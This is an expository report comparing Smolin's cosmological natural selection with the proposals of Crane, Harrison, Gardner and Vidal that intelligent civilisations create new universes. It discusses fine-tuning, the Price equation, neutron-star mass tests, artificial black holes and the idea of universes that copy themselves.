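# Intelligent life as the maker of universes: the proposals of Crane, Harrison, Gardner and Vidal

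## Fine-tuning and Smolin's natural selection of universes

Louis Crane, Edward Harrison, James Gardner and Clément Vidal have each proposed that intelligent life makes new universes. If it does, universes that suit intelligence could come to outnumber the rest, or intelligent beings could choose to make universes of that kind. Either would make it less surprising that our universe suits us. This report calls the four proposals "selection by intelligence". They are easiest to understand by comparison with an earlier hypothesis by the physicist Lee Smolin, in which universes reproduce without intelligence.

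### The puzzle of the constants

The constants are numbers, such as force strengths and particle masses, that physicists measure but cannot derive from theory. Smolin (2004), in *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle*, counts more than 20 in the standard model of particle physics and about 15 more in the standard model of cosmology. Fine-tuning, a term that does not imply a tuner, is the apparent fact that small changes in some constants, or in the universe's initial conditions, would leave a universe without life.

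The neutron is about 0.1 percent heavier than the proton, and because of this small difference a free neutron decays into a proton, after about fifteen minutes on average. The evolutionary biologist Andy Gardner (not James Gardner) and the physicist Joseph Conlon consider the reverse case in *Cosmological Natural Selection and the Purpose of the Universe* (2013). If the proton were heavier, free protons would decay into neutrons, hydrogen would be unstable, and chemistry as we know it would not exist. Smolin estimates that if the neutron were instead one percent heavier, the universe would contain nothing but hydrogen gas.

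The cosmological constant, the energy density of empty space, has a measured value on the order of one hydrogen atom's worth of energy per cubic metre. Quantum field theory implies contributions to it some 60 orders of magnitude larger. A constant that large would make the universe expand too fast for matter to gather into galaxies, which seem to require a value within a few orders of magnitude of the one we observe.

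"Within a few orders of magnitude" is not very fine unless one compares it with the 60. People dispute how fine the tuning is partly because the answer depends on the range from which a constant might have come, and nobody knows that range. The answer also depends on what else one allows to vary. Steven Weinberg's upper limit on the cosmological constant holds everything else fixed. Smolin (2012) points out in *A perspective on the landscape problem* that the limit rises a great deal if the size of the early universe's density ripples can change too. Victor Stenger argues against fine-tuning at length in *The Fallacy of Fine-Tuning* (2011).

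In *Is there a Darwinian Evolution of the Cosmos?*, the philosopher Rüdiger Vaas (1998) lists the usual responses to fine-tuning, assuming it is real. The values may be pure chance and need no explanation. A deeper theory may allow no other values. Someone may have designed them. Or there may be a multiverse, a large collection of universes with different constants. The weak anthropic principle, that observers can only find themselves in a universe that allows observers, would then apply. *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* (2026) describes the most popular version, in which space expands forever and keeps forming new bubble universes, each with its own constants.

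The anthropic principle explains little without a multiverse. Gardner and Conlon observe that if there is only one universe, the principle explains why an observed universe is complex, but not why a complex, observed universe exists instead of a simple, unobserved one. With a multiverse, if every combination of constants occurs somewhere, no measurement of ours can count against the idea, which is Smolin's main complaint. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2025) describes the view that the multiverse is untestable as prevailing among cosmologists, and tries to overturn it by deriving predictions.

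*Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) put the fine-tuning question to 1,675 readers of *Physics Magazine* and members of the American Physical Society, and no answer received a majority. Brute fact came first with 26.0 percent, followed by anthropic selection in a multiverse (19.9), a principle that sets the values (15.7) and an intelligent designer (8.9). A Darwinian process, for which the form gave the example "baby universes inside black holes", got 6.2 percent. This was an open online survey, so the figures describe only the people who chose to answer.

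### Universes that reproduce

Smolin proposed that last answer in 1992 and calls it cosmological natural selection. It builds on an idea from the 1960s, when John Archibald Wheeler wondered whether the matter collapsing inside a black hole might bounce and start a new universe with altered laws. Smolin added the idea that these alterations are small.

Smolin states two hypotheses in *The status of cosmological natural selection* (2006). According to general relativity, matter inside a black hole collapses to a singularity, a point of infinite density. His first hypothesis is that the collapse reverses before it reaches a singularity, and a new region of space expands from it. The new region is a daughter universe, and the universe containing the black hole is its parent. The second hypothesis is that the daughter's physical constants differ from the parent's by random amounts too small to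 change the number of black holes very much in one generation.

A universe whose constants favour black holes then has many daughter universes, which inherit nearly the same constants and so have many daughters themselves. After enough generations, almost every universe has constants near a peak, where any small change would lower the number of black holes or leave it the same. Smolin claims only that this peak is local, so it would be consistent with the hypothesis if constants very different from ours produced even more black holes.

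In Smolin's theory, life is a by-product of selection for black holes. Most black holes whose formation we understand begin as massive stars, which form in giant clouds of cold gas. Carbon monoxide cools the clouds by radiating heat away, while carbon dust and ice shield them from ultraviolet light. So constants that yield plenty of carbon, which life needs, also yield plenty of black holes. But life and black holes need not occur together. Vaas imagines universes with short-lived giant stars, many black holes and no life, and universes with life whose stars never collapse into black holes. He also doubts the role of carbon, since the first stars formed without any.

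### What selection needs

Gardner and Conlon show that "natural selection" can be an exact description here rather than a loose metaphor. They use an equation that George Price devised in 1970 for evolutionary genetics.

Number the universes of one generation with an index $i$. Let $c_i$ be the value of some constant in universe $i$, and let $b_i$ be the number of black holes there, which is also its number of daughters if each black hole makes exactly one. A bar marks an average over the whole generation, so $\bar{c}$ is the average value of the constant and $\bar{b}$ the average number of black holes. Finally, let $\Delta c_i$ be the average amount by which the daughters of universe $i$ differ from it. Then the change in the average constant from one generation to the next is

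$$\Delta\bar{c} = \mathrm{cov}\left(\frac{b_i}{\bar{b}},\, c_i\right) + \mathrm{E}\left(\frac{b_i}{\bar{b}}\,\Delta c_i\right)$$

The ratio $b_i/\bar{b}$ is the relative fitness of universe $i$. The covariance, cov, is the selection term. It is positive if universes with a high value of the constant tend to have more black holes than average, negative if they tend to have fewer, and zero if there is no such association. E means the average over all the universes of the generation. The term containing it is the transmission term, which is the change due to daughter universes differing from their parents.

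An invented example with two universes illustrates the equation. In one, the constant is 1 and there are 10 black holes; in the other, the constant is 2 and there are 30. The average constant is 1.5 and the relative fitnesses are 0.5 and 1.5, so the covariance is 0.25. If daughters copy their parents exactly, the transmission term is zero and the new average is 1.75, the average of ten daughters at 1 and thirty at 2. Heredity is the tendency of daughters to resemble their parent more than they resemble universes in general. If there were no heredity and every parent's daughters averaged 1.5, the transmission term would be −0.25, which would cancel the covariance and leave the average at 1.5. The average would also stay at 1.5 if heredity were perfect but both universes had 20 black holes, because the covariance would then be zero.

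So selection needs heredity and unequal reproduction. The equation has no term for death or for a struggle over resources, and the result would be the same if both parents in the example lasted forever.

Vaas had objected to this. He argued that the term "natural selection" misleads, because Darwin's theory depends on scarcity and universes that never touch cannot compete. Gardner and Conlon have the stronger argument on the mathematics. But without competition, nothing crowds out the infertile universes. They just become a smaller share of a growing total, so Smolin's claim is about proportions.

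Gardner and Conlon then prove that this kind of selection acts as if it had a design objective, so that later generations look increasingly designed to make black holes. The result is conditional, and they do not claim that the process drives the real multiverse. They also concede that universes share no common clock, so "generation" can only mean a count of ancestors, and that the physical meaning of a step from one generation to the next is very unclear.

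### Do black holes have daughters?

No one knows of a mechanism for the births or for the small changes. Smolin's reply in 2006 was that the theoretical case for bounces had grown much stronger, that string theory now offered a vast range of possible constants, and that biologists made successful predictions from Darwin's theory before they knew anything about molecular genetics. The last point is fair but limited. Darwin did not know how heredity worked, but he could see that it happened, and nobody has watched a universe take after its parent. As for string theory, a wide range of possible constants is no reason to expect small steps. Gardner and Conlon would expect large ones: if the constants can change at a bounce, so presumably can the list of forces and particles, and a daughter might lack long-range electromagnetism altogether. With jumps like that there is no heredity to speak of.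 (James Gardner later describes the gap as a missing copying device.)

Recent calculations describe the kind of bounce that Smolin needs for black holes to produce new universes, though they bear on his proposal less than one might hope. In *Gravitational Bounce from the Quantum Exclusion Principle*, Gaztañaga, Kumar and colleagues (2025) follow a uniform ball of matter as it collapses under ordinary general relativity. They suppose that matter has a maximum density $\rho_G$, at which its pressure turns strongly negative. The collapse then stops at a radius of $(8\pi G\rho_G/3)^{-1/2}$, where $G$ is Newton's gravitational constant, and turns into exponential expansion, while from outside the object still looks like a black hole.

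But the maximum density is a postulate. It is motivated by the exclusion principle, the rule that no two identical matter particles can occupy the same state. In neutron stars, this principle produces positive pressure. A follow-up, *Cosmological Bounce Relics* (2026), makes the same assumption.

Size is a further problem. Gaztañaga and colleagues consider a cloud with the mass of the observable universe, and the bounce stays inside the cloud's gravitational radius, the radius at which a given mass becomes a black hole. That radius is about 16 billion light years for the cloud, but only about 30 kilometres for a star of ten solar masses. If the model is applied to the black holes that Smolin counts, it seems to produce daughter universes far too small to contain a star, let alone make black holes of their own.

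The bounce ends differently in other models. *Bouncing Dust Collapse and Black-to-White Hole Transition on the Brane* (2026) treats our space as a surface in a higher-dimensional one, and the collapse opens into a second external region, which is closer to what Smolin had in mind. The calculation assumes a perfectly even cloud and leaves open whether the bounce would survive uneven collapse. Smolin himself says that singularities in black holes are generically very uneven. In *Phenomenology of bouncing black holes in quantum gravity* (2015), the matter comes back out into our own universe, so there is no daughter universe. Even a confirmed bounce, then, would not show that black holes produce new universes. None of these calculations supplies the small change in constants that Smolin's proposal requires.

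Gardner and Conlon raise a different difficulty, about entropy. A black hole's entropy $S$ is a quarter of its horizon's area, measured in units of the Planck length squared, and it corresponds to about $e^S$ internal states, an enormous but finite number. If a daughter universe is inside, its states ought to be among those $e^S$, but a universe would naturally have far more. A defender can answer that the formula counts only the states that can affect someone outside. Physicists have not settled the question, so this answer adds another assumption to the hypothesis.

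### Is our universe typical?

Even if every premise of Smolin's argument holds, it shows only that most universes lie near a peak in black hole production, not that ours does. Vaas argues that Smolin must also assume that our universe is typical, that this assumption has no independent support, and that a defender could always drop it if the data were unfavourable.

Smolin replies that this is the ordinary assumption behind any use of probability, and he is surely right that a theory is less convincing if it makes our universe highly atypical. His position weakens if universes also form as bubbles, as in the standard multiverse, since that process would produce them at random and in far greater numbers. In that case, he asks us to consider only universes with a long line of black-hole ancestors and to suppose that ours is typical of them. He thinks this adds nothing that the hypothesis did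 not already assume. That may be true, but he objects when users of the anthropic principle also pick out a sub-collection in which we count as typical.

### The neutron-star test

Smolin's best argument for his hypothesis has always been that observation could refute it, by showing that a slight change to one constant would produce many more black holes. His favourite candidate is the mass of the strange quark. When a massive star explodes, the remnant becomes a neutron star if it is light enough, and otherwise a black hole. If the strange quark were light enough, particles called kaons would form inside neutron stars, soften the matter there and lower the maximum mass of a neutron star. More remnants would then become black holes. Since the strange quark's mass has little effect on the rest of star formation, selection should have lowered it, and heavy neutron stars should not exist.

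The neutron star mass that would contradict Smolin's theory has changed over time. When he published *Cosmology as a Problem in Critical Phenomena* (1995), astronomers had measured the masses of about 18 neutron stars, and all fell below the limit within error. In *Using neutron stars and primordial black holes to test theories of quantum gravity* (1997), he wrote that a pulsar (a neutron star that emits regular radio pulses) above 2.5 solar masses would refute the theory. In 2006 he gave the predicted maximum as about 1.6. Brown, Lee and Rho argued in *Kaon Condensation, Black Holes and Cosmological Natural Selection* (2008) that a star of about 2 solar masses or more would seriously damage or falsify the whole chain of reasoning. By 2012 astronomers had measured a star of 1.97 solar masses, and Smolin had raised the limit to just under 2, citing newer work on kaon matter. He accepted that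 a confirmed mass of 2.4 would contradict it.

Later measurements count against Smolin's prediction. *Spin effects in superfluidity, neutron matter and neutron stars* (2026) lists the pulsar PSR J0740+6620 at 2.08 ± 0.07 solar masses. In *PSR J0952-0607*, Romani, Beleznay and colleagues (2025) put another pulsar at 2.35 ± 0.11 solar masses and conclude from all the heavy pulsars that the maximum mass exceeds 2.12 solar masses at three-sigma confidence.

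Observations have ruled out the limit of 1.6 solar masses, and the limit of 2 survives only on the most cautious reading. The estimate of 2.35 comes partly from modelling the light of a companion star, and Romani and colleagues warn that such estimates can change. Earlier work using this method put a third pulsar at 2.01, but the figure is now 1.81. Radio timing alone, which they recommend to cautious theorists, gives a three-sigma lower bound of 1.93 on the maximum mass. On that bound, Smolin's revised prediction can still hold if the maximum lies between 1.93 and 2 solar masses.

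One of his other two predictions is that inflation, the burst of rapid expansion in the very early universe, should depend on a single parameter. Otherwise, stronger density ripples could have filled a large universe with early black holes. In 2012 Smolin judged this prediction consistent with all observations. The other is that few stars should have formed before there was carbon to cool the gas. Bramante and Raj (2024), in *Cosmology of self-replicating universes in black holes*, call this uncertain, because hydrogen clouds can collapse without carbon and the James Webb Space Telescope has found unexpectedly bright galaxies at very early times.

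The cosmologist Alexander Vilenkin has also offered a theoretical objection. He argues that in the far future, rare quantum fluctuations in nearly empty space will eventually produce far more black holes than stars ever did, and that a slightly larger cosmological constant would enormously increase their number. Smolin answers that this extrapolates present physics to timescales some $10^{60}$ times longer than any we have access to, and that most of these black holes would be the tiniest ones, for which there is no trusted theory. His answer seems reasonable, but it does not resolve the problem of neutron stars, which exist today.

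Bramante and Raj grant that, at face value, one could call Smolin's original version falsified, but they want to keep the idea and change the test. In experiments with kestrels, adding eggs to a clutch or removing them left the birds with fewer grandchildren. By analogy, a change that gives a universe more black holes may leave its descendants worse off. They propose instead that heavy dark-matter particles will turn most old, burnt-out stars into black holes within about a hundred trillion years, around the time the last ordinary stars go out. Underground detectors, they suggest, could find such particles. The repair is ingenious, but if a small change that yields more black holes no longer counts against the hypothesis, Smolin loses his central prediction and most of his case for preferring natural selection to the anthropic principle.

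## Crane and Harrison on civilisations that produce universes

In Smolin's account, life is a by-product and has no effect on how universes reproduce. The mathematical physicist Louis Crane gives it a role in *Possible Implications of the Quantum Theory of Gravity* (1994). He keeps both of Smolin's hypotheses and adds that successful industrial civilisations will eventually create black holes. He calls the combination the meduso-anthropic principle.

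### Crane's argument

Crane splits his premise into two claims: civilisations will want black holes, and they will be able to make them.

Scientists who could build a black hole would want to out of curiosity, since it is about the most extreme high-energy phenomenon in physics. Crane thinks the need for energy is a much more compelling motive. Stars are using up the universe's hydrogen, and in a few hundred billion years any surviving civilisation will need another fuel. According to Stephen Hawking's theory, black holes give off radiation, and smaller ones are hotter and radiate faster. A civilisation could feed any kind of matter into a small black hole and get its mass back as energy, whereas nuclear reactions release less than one percent of the mass of their fuel.

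The black holes that stars leave behind are too big and too cold for this. Crane suggested two ways to make smaller ones. A civilisation could build a huge sphere of gamma-ray lasers, all aimed at the centre. The exclusion principle does not apply to photons, so any number of them can occupy the same small space. The civilisation could instead drive long, thin cylinders of ordinary matter into each other at nearly the speed of light. Relativity would shorten the cylinders and increase their effective mass, making them denser. In 1994 Crane imagined a civilisation that could turn a solar system into one machine and run it on the whole output of a star.

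If all this is right, universes with successful civilisations have extra daughter universes, which inherit nearly the same constants and so tend to have civilisations too. Crane concludes that after many generations almost every universe would contain intelligence. His name for the idea, the meduso-anthropic principle, comes from jellyfish, which alternate between a swimming medusa and a polyp. Each form produces the other, and the two can look so different that they are hard to recognise as one species. In the metaphor, intelligent beings are the medusae, and black holes with their new universes are the polyps.

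In Crane's proposal, civilisations can produce universes without intending to. Crane made this point in reply to Clément Vidal, whose own proposal came later. Vidal (2009) reprinted Crane's essay in revised form in *The Evolution and Development of the Universe* and added nine comments. He asked where a civilisation in a dying universe would find the energy to make black holes, and why it would bother making new universes if black holes had already solved its energy problem. Crane conceded part of the first point, saying that the energy supply would last a very long time but end when the matter ran out, and that he was sorry he had written "forever". He answered the second by saying that new universes are "only a byproduct" of the black holes civilisations will make for power and for travel to other stars. He added that he was not convinced altruism had ever played much of a role in history,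 except as an excuse.

In the 1994 essay, Crane also suggests that selection would tune history as well as physics, so that civilisations would avoid countless disasters, and he asks why nobody discovered the atom bomb a few years earlier. This does not follow from his premises, because a daughter universe inherits constants, which do not determine what happens in the 1940s. At most, selection could favour constants that give civilisations better odds of survival. The revised version keeps the general claim but drops the question about the bomb.

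### Are a few black holes enough?

Crane argues that intelligence would spread even if civilisations made only a few black holes as experiments, because a small advantage repeated over enough generations always wins. He gives no numbers, so the arithmetic that follows is not his.

Suppose that civilisations multiply a universe's number of daughters by $1+e$. If daughters are always inhabited or uninhabited like their parent, the ratio of inhabited to uninhabited universes grows by a factor of $(1+e)^g$ over $g$ generations. If civilisations double the number of daughters, $e$ is 1 and the ratio doubles each generation. With one inhabited universe for every 1,000 uninhabited ones at the start, the two kinds are about equally common after ten generations, since $2^{10}$ is 1,024. After twenty, inhabited universes outnumber uninhabited ones by about a thousand to one.

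Now let a fraction $m$ of an inhabited universe's daughters lose the trait, meaning that their constants no longer allow civilisations, and suppose that no uninhabited universe ever regains it. While inhabited universes are rare, their ratio to the others grows only if

$$(1+e)(1-m) > 1$$

With $e = 1$, this condition is easy to meet, since up to half the daughters can lose the trait. But Crane's claim that *almost all* universes would contain intelligence requires more than growth. With imperfect copying, the inhabited share levels off at $1 - m(1+e)/e$, which is 80 percent if $e = 1$ and one daughter in ten loses the trait.

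The experimental case requires knowing how many black holes already exist. SISSA's *There are 40 billion billions of Black Holes in the Universe*, a summary of research at the institute in Trieste, puts the number of stellar black holes in the observable universe at about $4 \times 10^{19}$. The underlying study, *The Black Hole Mass Function Across Cosmic Times I* (2021), gives their total mass as about 50 million solar masses per cubic megaparsec. Across the observable universe, this implies a plausible average of about 14 solar masses per black hole.

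A thousand artificial black holes would therefore make $e$ equal to $2.5 \times 10^{-17}$. Inhabited universes would still catch up after about $3 \times 10^{17}$ generations if copying were perfect. If it is imperfect, their share grows only when fewer than one daughter in $4 \times 10^{16}$ loses the trait. So Crane is right about the limit of infinitely many generations, provided copying is almost perfect.

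Small changes in the constants add up over $10^{17}$ generations, even if, as a defender could say, they seldom carry a universe out of the habitable range in a single generation. Universes also differ in how many natural black holes they produce. If a change in the constants raised that number by one part in a billion and made life impossible, it would still spread, even though each universe with the change would lose a thousand experiments. Selection on this scale would be the kind Smolin proposed, and intelligence would make no practical difference to it.

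In *Are Black Hole Starships Possible* (2009), Crane and Westmoreland calculate that a black hole useful as an energy source would have a radius of a few attometres (an attometre is $10^{-18}$ metres, about a thousandth of a proton's radius). It would weigh around a million tonnes and last for decades to centuries. To double the number of black holes in the observable universe, civilisations would have to make $4 \times 10^{19}$ of these, with a total mass of only about two percent of the sun's. Spread over ten billion galaxies, that would be four billion holes per galaxy. A civilisation that ran on black holes could conceivably make that many.

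Crane explicitly counts a million-tonne black hole as equal to one left by a star, because in the solutions of general relativity he relies on, every black hole opens into a new universe, whatever its size. He acknowledges that relativists dispute whether the parts of those solutions containing the new universes describe anything real. If size does matter, as in the bounce model of Gaztañaga and colleagues, Crane's holes are even less promising sources of new universes than those left by stars.

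### Making a black hole out of light

Crane (2010), in *Stardrives and Spinoza*, accepts that his principle fails if artificial black holes are impossible or useless. Trapping natural ones would not help, because it adds no daughter universes. He had by then also brought the project forward, from hundreds of billions of years away to a few centuries away. He describes a laser of about ten billion tonnes, the size of a small asteroid, which robots would assemble near the sun. A square solar panel a few hundred kilometres on each side, orbiting a million kilometres from the sun, would collect enough energy in a year to make one black hole.

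Even producing the gamma rays would be difficult, because they would need far more energy than the few million electronvolts typical of gamma rays from atomic nuclei. A photon with a wavelength of one attometre has an energy of 1.24 trillion electronvolts. Crane thinks this requirement is pessimistic, because gravity would help to focus the pulse, and he hopes that a nuclear laser might reach about 16 billion electronvolts.

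Álvarez-Domínguez, Garay and colleagues (2024), in *No black holes from light*, raise a more basic objection. Above about $10^{18}$ volts per metre, an electric field's energy readily turns into pairs of electrons and positrons, a process known as the Schwinger effect. Forming a black hole of radius $R$ from light alone requires a field of about $10^{27}$ volts divided by $R$, which is $10^{45}$ volts per metre for a radius of one attometre. Long before the field gets that strong, the pairs leave the region at almost the speed of light and take the energy with them.

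In the model used by Álvarez-Domínguez and colleagues, light flows steadily into a sphere, and particle pairs carry energy out at a rate that rises with the cube of the field's strength, so the field stops growing once the losses match the inflow. To reach the strength needed for a black hole, the incoming power would have to exceed about $10^{84}$ watts for each metre of radius, or $10^{66}$ watts for Crane's hole. The brightest quasars emit about $10^{41}$ watts. They conclude that light cannot form black holes with radii between $10^{-29}$ and $10^{8}$ metres, and Crane's attometre is well inside that range.

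The model may not apply to Crane's machine, however. It assumes that the hole fills slowly compared with the time the pairs take to escape, which holds only while the total power stays well below about $10^{51}$ watts. Crane's machine would fire a single pulse, delivering a million tonnes' worth of energy to an attometre-wide region at roughly $10^{52}$ watts for a few times $10^{-27}$ seconds. Álvarez-Domínguez and colleagues do not consider such powers because nothing in nature comes near them. That is reasonable for laboratories and quasars, but less so for a civilisation that stores up a year of sunlight.

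Don Page (2025), in *Light Black Holes from Light*, shows that the gap is real in principle. Photons travelling in exactly the same direction do not produce pairs, however intense the beam, so he imagines two short, broad pulses meeting head on. Pairs can form only where the pulses overlap, and if the pulses are short enough compared with their width, a black hole captures nearly all of the energy before the pairs escape. In theory, this works down to almost the Planck length, about $10^{-35}$ metres. Page still agrees that black holes made mainly of light are highly implausible in our universe, whether produced by nature or by "any foreseeable human activity". *Quantization of charged fields in the presence of intense electromagnetic fields* (2025) repeats the 2024 calculation but describes such black holes as "highly implausible" under present-day conditions, where the earlier paper had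 "impossible".

A sphere of lasers pointing inwards looks like a bad design for Crane's proposal, and no one has shown how to build a good one.

The calculation does not cover colliding cylinders of matter, which face a separate difficulty because fast motion shortens a cylinder only along its length. For a head-on collision to form a black hole, the energy must also fit within roughly the hole's radius from side to side. A cylinder one atom wide could therefore make no black hole much smaller than an atom, which is a hundred million times wider than the one Crane wants. Making a hole of that size would take about half a year of the sun's entire output, and it would radiate no more than about a watt. That might be enough for an experiment, but not for a power station. The revised essay leaves the cylinders out without comment. Their size limit is awkward for Crane, because they would at best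 supply a few experimental holes, the case in which selection needs almost perfect copying.

In *Searching for Extraterrestrial Civilizations Using gamma Ray Telescopes* (2019), Crane proposes looking for evidence that other civilisations have made black holes by searching for starships powered by small ones. Such a ship should appear as a point source of very energetic gamma rays that changes halfway through the voyage, when the ship turns round to slow down. A discovery would show that civilisations can make black holes and want to, but not whether those black holes produce daughter universes.

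### Harrison's makers

The cosmologist Edward Harrison, of the University of Massachusetts, published his own version in the *Quarterly Journal of the Royal Astronomical Society* in 1995 and returned to it in 1998. In his version, intelligent beings create universes knowingly. ProSocial World (2016) describes the 1995 article as the first peer-reviewed case that intelligence plays a part in the reproduction of universes.

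Smithsonian magazine's *Phenomena, Comment & Notes* quotes the core of the argument. Intelligent life in parent universes creates offspring universes. In offspring that are fit to live in, new life evolves, becomes highly intelligent and creates further universes. "Universes unfit for inhabitation lack intelligent life and cannot reproduce." The constants may change slightly at each step, either at random, as in Darwinian evolution, or by design, as in genetic engineering. Either way, fitness for life spreads because only universes with intelligent life have descendants.

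In *Radical science*, the science writer Marcus Chown reports why Harrison wanted a new explanation of fine-tuning. Harrison told him that believing God designed the universe "terminates further scientific enquiry", and that the anthropic explanation requires countless lifeless universes, which he called "waste on a truly cosmic scale". If superior but natural beings made our universe, its creation becomes a subject for science.

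The complaint about waste is weak. Most of our own universe is lifeless too, and nobody takes that as evidence against its existence. One of Harrison's own explanations for the first makers also involves waste. He suggested that they came from either God or an initial collection of random universes, mostly lifeless, of which at least one happened to suit life. His objection to God is better, though it would apply equally to makers nobody could ever learn anything about. John Byl published a reply to Harrison in the same journal in 1996.

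Harrison relied on a scheme by the physicists Edward Farhi, Alan Guth and Jemal Guven for making a universe, which starts from about ten kilograms of matter. He did not think the details important. He argued that if beings of our limited intelligence can think of plausible schemes, much more intelligent beings might know how to carry one out. That is possible, but they might instead know why it cannot work. If a law of physics rules it out, greater intelligence would not help.

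Harrison's 1995 article suggested several motives for making universes, according to Vaas (2019) in *Life, Intelligence, and the Selection of Universes*. The makers may want to test their theories and technology, to create a universe more hospitable to intelligence than their own, or to move into the new universe. Harrison also told Chown that some beings might be so advanced that their children make universes the way ours make plasticine figures.

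Harrison also thought his proposal explained why human beings can understand the universe, which Einstein had called the most incomprehensible thing about it. In Harrison's account, the makers had to understand their own universe well enough to produce another, and they made ours like theirs, so minds can understand ours too.

This argument does not require the makers to care about being understood. If universes reproduce only through beings who have mastered their physics, then universes with hopelessly obscure physics leave no descendants. But the argument covers only minds good enough to make universes. It doesn't explain why we, who cannot make them, have got as far as quantum theory. For that, Harrison needs to assume that the makers were "basically like ourselves" (Chown's words), which seems at odds with the idea of children making universes for fun.

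### By accident or on purpose

Crane's proposal assumes less about the makers' motives, since they need only want energy, as most living things do, while Harrison's makers must want to create universes. But Harrison's proposal works with far fewer new universes. He supposes that one civilisation in each of the observable universe's ten billion galaxies makes a single universe. Our universe would then have ten billion daughters and, if they all did the same, $10^{20}$ granddaughters, while a lifeless universe would have none.

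If rival universes never reproduce, the line survives as long as each inhabited universe has on average more than one inhabited daughter. Harrison's makers could fail in almost all of their ten billion attempts and still increase. Failures don't worry him, because they will never have life in them. But failed attempts still produce universes, so if nine in ten fail, nine in ten of the new universes are lifeless, which is the kind of waste he disliked. Inhabited universes become the majority only if makers succeed in more than half of their attempts.

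Harrison must also assume that universes rarely start without help. If every natural black hole produces one, as Smolin and Crane suppose, then ten billion deliberate universes add only one for every four billion natural ones. In the terms used for Crane, $e$ is then $2.5 \times 10^{-10}$, and the makers lose nearly all of their advantage. Crane's proposal requires black holes to produce universes, whereas Harrison's works much better if natural ones do not, so the two proposals support each other less than their similarity suggests.

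Deliberate making could supply the heredity for which Smolin has no mechanism, but this depends on the makers' motive. Makers who only want to prove that it can be done have no reason to choose one set of constants over another, and those who want to improve on the parent universe will change them on purpose. Vaas points out in *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) that makers who mean to move in would want to keep the laws and constants as they are, since otherwise they would die on arrival. This is the best reason anyone has given for faithful copying, but it requires that makers be able to enter the new universe. Crane told Vidal that the new universes "are not accessible to us" and remain forever in our future. If he is right, makers could neither emigrate nor check how the experiment went.

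In his later writing, Crane separates accident from purpose less sharply than his remark about by-products suggests. In the same reply to Vidal, he estimates that the black hole generator would need a workforce like the one that built the pyramids and as much time as it took to build a cathedral. People might not keep up such an effort just for cheap energy. Crane thinks they might need something like a religious motive, and that the meduso-anthropic principle, which gives intelligence a part in forming the universe, could provide one. He finds the prospect attractive, but is "not inclined to attempt to start it".

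## Gardner and Vidal on intelligence as the copier and designer of universes

Crane assumed, as Smolin did, that daughter universes resemble their parents, while Harrison left it to the makers to produce the resemblance. James Gardner, whom ProSocial World calls an amateur cosmologist, thought that Smolin's scheme lacked the parts needed to produce this resemblance and that life could supply them. He published the idea in 2000 and expanded it in his 2003 book *Biocosm*. He called it the selfish biocosm, after Richard Dawkins's selfish gene, because he sees life and intelligence as the means by which the universe copies itself.

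### The four parts of a self-copying machine

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what a machine would need to build another like itself. It needs a blueprint that describes it, a factory that can build whatever a blueprint describes, a copier that can duplicate the blueprint, and a controller that runs the steps in order. The controller has the copier make a second blueprint and the factory build a new machine. It then separates the two machines and puts the second blueprint inside the new one. Without that blueprint, the new machine would work but could not reproduce. In a living cell, the blueprint is the DNA, and the cell has machinery for copying it and for regulating its own division.

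In *The Physical Constants as Biosignature*, Gardner (2005) gives the laws and constants of physics the role of DNA, as both the recipe by which a universe develops and the blueprint for the next one. The copier is a biosphere that, in the very distant future, has spread through the whole cosmos. The controller is the long process of biological and technological evolution. Vidal (2010) presents the scheme as a table in *Computational and Biological Analogies for Understanding Fine-Tuned Parameters in Physics*, with the universe at large as the factory.

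Gardner objects that Smolin's universes have neither a copier nor a controller, and that nothing can evolve by Darwinian selection without them. He quotes Dawkins, who said of Smolin's idea that any Darwinian theory depends on "the strong phenomenon of heredity". But heredity requires only that daughters resemble their parents, whatever the mechanism. Price's equation has a term for how far daughters differ from their parents, but it doesn't include the cause of the difference. If matter went through a bounce and every constant stayed within a billionth of its old value, that would be heredity, even though nothing had copied the constants.

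Von Neumann needed a copier because his blueprint was a separate object that the factory would not reproduce by itself. The physical constants are features of how matter and space behave, with no separate record in the universe. They might persist through a bounce without a copier, but nobody knows whether they do. Smolin wrote in 2004 that there had been no detailed studies of whether the change in each generation is small.

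So Gardner is right that something is missing, but calling the biosphere a copier does not supply the missing physics. He would still have to explain how living things could give a new universe the constants of the old one. His controller is even vaguer. Von Neumann's controller carries out a definite sequence of steps, but evolution has no such sequence that ends in making a universe. Vidal's table describes the controller as "a cosmic process, aiming at universe reproduction", which gives the controller's task but not the steps for carrying it out.

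### Gardner's tests

Gardner wants his hypothesis to count as science and proposes several tests. One is whether life and advanced intelligence arise robustly. If the constants work like DNA, they should produce both about as reliably as a species' DNA produces members of that species. In his thesis, *The Beginning and the End* (2013, published as a book in 2014), Clément Vidal lists four predictions that Gardner drew from the hypothesis: the search for extraterrestrial intelligence will succeed, species other than primates will prove to be evolving towards sentience, artificial-life research will produce a conscious artefact, and transhuman intelligence will emerge.

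Vidal is sympathetic, but he considers these general conjectures rather than precise tests. Building a superhuman mind, for instance, would show that our physics allows one, which someone who regards the constants as a brute fact could accept without changing their view. A better test is whether intelligence arises robustly. Gardner's hypothesis is incompatible with a universe in which intelligence was a freak event, whereas the anthropic explanation requires only that observers arise somewhere, however rarely.

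Gardner also predicts that the universe can reach a final state with the greatest possible capacity for computation. He thought this fitted both the physicist Seth Lloyd's description of the most powerful computer that physics allows and a cyclic model in which the universe contracts and expands again. Vidal points out that the cyclic model needs a final collapse, which the accelerating expansion of our universe makes unlikely. It is also hard to see what observation today could count against a prediction about what is possible in the far future.

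Finally, Gardner says that his hypothesis implies constants that favour life, which is what we find. He calls this a retrodiction, an implication about something already known, and gives the example of Einstein's theory accounting for a known oddity in Mercury's orbit. But Einstein's success favoured his theory over Newton's, which gave the wrong figure for Mercury. The constants don't favour Gardner's hypothesis over its rivals in this way, because anthropic selection, a divine designer and Harrison's makers also lead us to expect a universe that allows life. People proposed or adapted all three to explain that fact. Gardner partly accepts this. He says the retrodiction is a valid test only if the hypothesis also makes new predictions and agrees with neighbouring sciences, so his case depends mostly on this robustness.

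In another 2005 paper, Gardner tried a version in which the universe's history forms a closed loop in time, so that its far future leads back to its beginning. Such a universe is its own parent and needs no outside maker, but it has no siblings, so there is no population for selection to work on.

### Trial and error in simulation

Vidal makes a different objection, that Smolin's process is very unlikely to produce a fine-tuned universe. According to fine-tuning arguments, small changes in the constants ruin a universe, yet Smolin's daughter universes differ from their parents by small random changes. But if the copying were perfect, there would be no evolution.

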